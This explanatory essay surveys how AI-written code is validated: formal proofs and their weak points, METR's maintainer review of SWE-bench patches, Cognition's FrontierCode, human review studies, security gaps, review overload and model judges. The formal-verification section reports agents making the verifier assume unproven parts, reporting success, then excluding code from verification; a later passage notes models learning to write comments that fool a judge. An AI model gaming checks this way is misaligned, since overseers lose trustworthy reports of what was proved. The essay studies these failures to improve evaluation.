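Most proofs concern a program's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Philipp's programs could therefore fail because of a compiler bug. Lao and Trummer cite a study that reported 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM. The same study found no wrong-code bugs in the verified parts of the compiler CompCert after about six years of processor time of testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided the problem by proving their theorem about xv6's machine code.

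A verified program may also depend on unverified libraries. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran the verified zlib on many unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a way to make the program stop working that the specification had not ruled out.

Proofs about hardware rely on a model of it, and the model can be wrong. The xv6 project found a bug in the standard model of its processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the whole machine with an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, but such comparisons are themselves tests. The proof did expose an error that testing had missed. The kernel never turned on a memory setting that starts off under the official hardware specification, so it could fail on a machine that followed the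 specification. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that turned the setting on by default.

The checker can be wrong too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed that a bug in Lean could make it display a false proof as checked. In July, someone had used a different bug, in the kernel itself, to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

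Independently written kernels reduce this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Automatic solvers are larger than proof kernels and harder to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) therefore has a solver produce evidence for each answer, which a smaller, verified program then checks. For the software in the study, this meant Verus's users no longer had to trust its solver.

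Agents can also get past a sound checker by making it skip the difficult parts. One of Philipp's agents used a command that made the verifier assume whatever the agent had failed to prove, then reported success. After he banned the command, agents excluded code from verification instead. He could not ban exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person therefore has to check which parts of a program the proof covers.

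## Can people or other models validate code by reading it?

Someone who reads a program can reason about inputs that no test contains. For example, a reader who knows that Python sets have no fixed order can see from the last line of ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 that the list may come out unsorted. A reader can also judge things that tests and proofs usually leave out, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. Most software projects therefore use code review, in which a second person reads a proposed change before anyone merges it into the project. But the reader may miss a fault or object to code that works, and there may be more code than anyone has time to read.

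### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of human review with SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers read 296 patches that five models had written for three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed them and came from METR's small check for false rejections. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed as they normally would, except that they could not run the projects' automatic checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

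The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline to adjust the models' scores for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

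The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and the 50% in the example could be between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

Maintainers can reject code that works, so the gap is also not a false-acceptance rate. METR recorded a main reason for each rejection. Two of the reasons were functional faults, either failing to solve the issue or breaking other code. A third was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed but, in the maintainers' judgement, did not solve the issue. Many more of Claude 4 Opus's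 rejected patches had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

Maintainers rejecting patches over minor details does not seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By this standard, the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

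METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after reviewers' first comments. Better prompts might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from late 2025, and the patches covered only 95 issues. The evidence that the gap was widening is weak. METR estimated a rate of 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

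### FrontierCode's review criteria

A maintainer's opinion is hard to obtain and reproduce. FrontierCode, which Cognition published in June 2026, has maintainers write down their criteria once so that a computer can apply them to every patch. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a patch that misses only minor criteria worth 20% of the total scores 80%.

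Several of the checks address problems with ordinary tests. The agent must write its own tests, and these have to fail on the original code, which rules out tests that pass whatever the code does. If a correct patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit. This could prevent false rejections like those in pylint-4551, where the tests import a function not named in the issue. But it could also let a wrong patch through if the model makes the tests too lenient.

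To assess code quality, a language model reads the patch and compares it with a maintainer's written criterion. One task asked for a function that prints every warning to the error stream with the prefix "warning:". For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was correct, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, each multi-line warning would be split between two places, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

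Cognition's announcement makes two different claims about FrontierCode's accuracy. One is that its false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and the other is that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". Either would be a large improvement, but readers can't work out FrontierCode's own error rate without knowing the rate it is compared with. An 81% reduction would turn an error rate of 10% into 1.9% and one of 40% into 7.6%.

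Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, for example, the agent should fix both. The scores, in per cent, fell for every model in Cognition's comparison:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
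|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and it trained SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented the model's score on version 1.1 as its headline result. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth on the new version. Cognition published this result, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that it designs the benchmark to favor its own model.

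Outsiders cannot check much more than that, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode 1.1 results from Cognition's leaderboard and marks the benchmark "Not enough info". The other possible verdicts are "Verified" and "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements its tests assume. Publishing those requirements without giving away the tasks is hard. An independent auditor with confidential access might be a reasonable compromise.

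### How well do people find faults?

Before language models, careful reading compared well with testing. In an experiment published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs, either by reading the code or by using one of two testing methods. The professionals found more faults by reading, but the students did no better by reading than with the better testing method. Readers most accurately estimated what share of the faults they had found. They worked out what each piece of the program did, combined these descriptions and compared the result with the specification, which takes much longer than skimming a code change.

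Neil Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those who could use an assistant based on Codex wrote less secure code than those who could not, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. The experiment didn't test people reviewing finished programs, so it doesn't show how many faults a careful reviewer would miss.

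*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested review more directly. OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, including programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The comparison does not represent current practice, because the model is old and paid contractors do not know the code as well as a project's own maintainers.

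More recent work suggests that readers and tests find different problems. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each build a program that compares the DNA of several species and draws their family tree, using the same series of 14 prompts and no starting code. The researchers checked intermediate results with a small set of tests, then asked volunteer developers to review the code. The reviewers found many problems that the tests could not detect, especially with whether the code was ready for production. Because the study covered only one project, it cannot show how often readers find or miss faults in general.

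Experts also approve faulty code. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, its reviewers and automated audits often found mishandled edge cases in changes that maintainers had merged. An agent found a security vulnerability in one of these changes, and Cognition reported it to the project after a person confirmed it.

### Code that works but is not secure

Functional tests often don't check security. Suppose a program should send users any file they request from a public folder. A test requests `report.pdf`, receives it and passes. But if the program just adds the requested name to the folder's path, someone can request `../private/passwords.txt`, where `..` means "go up one folder", and receive a file that should be secret. The specification probably doesn't mention such a request, because whoever wrote it was thinking about ordinary users.

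*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) measured how often working code is also secure, using 200 feature requests from open-source projects. A coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five-sixths of the working solutions therefore had a vulnerability. The researchers chose features that human programmers had originally implemented insecurely, so the vulnerability rate for ordinary features should be lower.

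Newer models seem to do much better, although the gap between correctness and security remains. In Al Mamun and Uddin's test of Claude Code, 94.2% of the programs behaved correctly, but at most 87.5% were secure, because every attempt at six of the 48 tasks was insecure. A score for correct behaviour alone would miss these failures.

A reviewer who knows common attacks can recognise the fault in the file program from a single line. But the reviewer has to think of the attack, and under time pressure may accept the code because the example works. Perry and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, since they had working code and no failing test to make them doubt it.

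### What happens when there is too much to read

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code to review much faster than the number of reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with unlimited use of AI tools. After ten months, the company had nearly reached that goal, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

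The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore about doubled. The company's records show how the reviewers coped:

| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89 | 68 |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39 | 21 |
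| An automated review by AI | 19 | 84 |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures do not prove that reviewers stopped reading. But the changes had also become longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It does make it unlikely that there were many obviously broken changes, but it is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before.

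A revert happens only if a merged change is faulty and someone notices and decides to undo it. The revert rate is 2% whether 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, or 8% are faulty and they revert a quarter. Less human attention could plausibly cause such a shift, because more faults would get through and fewer people would notice them.

Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their former level, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, however, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This test would miss fixes by other developers, faults that surfaced months later, and code that works but is hard to maintain.

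The number of reverts can also rise while the revert rate stays the same. If the amount of code triples and the rate stays at 2%, the company has three times as many changes to revert. The actual number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its former level.

Public projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than comparable changes by the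 same author in the same month. The lower review rate in public projects may therefore depend partly on who uses AI and for what.

Developers report that they lack understanding as well as time when they review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked how well they understood the code they reviewed, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

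CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding that human reviewers were overloaded. The survey's results broadly agree with the company records, but the records suggest that respondents may have overstated how thoroughly code is reviewed. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. Many of these reviews could be quick approvals, because the question did not cover how closely reviewers read the code.

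### Models as reviewers

A model has time to read every change and check it against a long list of known mistakes. Models that now review code may also run tests or search the project, but a model judge in the narrow sense only reads the specification and the program, then gives a verdict. Predicting what code will do by reading it is harder than running it. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained far less from reviewing its own code than from seeing test results.

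High accuracy alone doesn't make a judge useful. If 90% of a model's programs are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches none of the wrong ones. Suppose another judge catches 60% of the wrong programs and rejects 10% of the correct ones. It is right only 87% of the time, but it lowers the share of wrong programs among those approved from 10% to 4.7%.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) avoids this problem by showing judges one correct and one incorrect program for the same task, so that guessing is right half the time. It compared 26 models, and those that reason at length before answering were clearly better judges. Even a small reasoning model could do better than much larger models specially trained to judge. But swapping the order of the two programs could change a judge's accuracy substantially. A user can ask for a verdict in both orders and disregard it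 if it changes. Judges did worse when they had to score programs one at a time, which is the usual situation in code review.

Other irrelevant features also affect the verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed variable names and comments without changing what the programs did. This affected all the judges it tested, and some changes raised scores while others lowered them. A comment saying the code was correct could make a wrong program look better. Asking the judge to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem, because the judge still did not run them. Both benchmarks tested models that are now more than a year old, so newer judges may be harder to mislead. The risk is greatest when a model is trained to satisfy such a judge, since it can learn to write whatever comments the judge rewards.

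A judge may also favour its own work. This is difficult to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answer is often right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where researchers can check which answer is better. Much of the preference in capable models was justified. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they did, they were more biased towards those answers than weaker models were towards theirs.

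When a model judges answers to a question that is hard for it, it may prefer its own wrong answer only because any plausible mistake can fool it. Suppose it chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and chooses another model's equally wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. Only the five-point difference is evidence that it favors its own answers.

Better models will not necessarily be more impartial. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. That is indirect evidence about code review. Mantell and Stewart report that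 an earlier set of these tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

The bias does not seem to come simply from seeing the author's name. *The Quiet Bundling* gave two coding agents 25 pieces of Python code, randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody in particular. Neither agent rated code more favourably when the label named its own company's product. However, the agents did not have to judge code they had written themselves. A model may approve its own code because it misreads the request the same way when reviewing as it did when writing, and removing the author's name would not prevent that.

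In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Using a different model for review should help, since it may not share every mistake. But Egashira and colleagues got only a limited gain from combining three models' test suites, which suggests that a different model would still miss some mistakes.

Organisations can also have a person check the AI reviewer's work, and 74% of respondents said that someone always or usually verifies what the tool flags. This catches false alarms. To estimate how many faults the tool misses, someone also has to read a random sample of the changes it approved.
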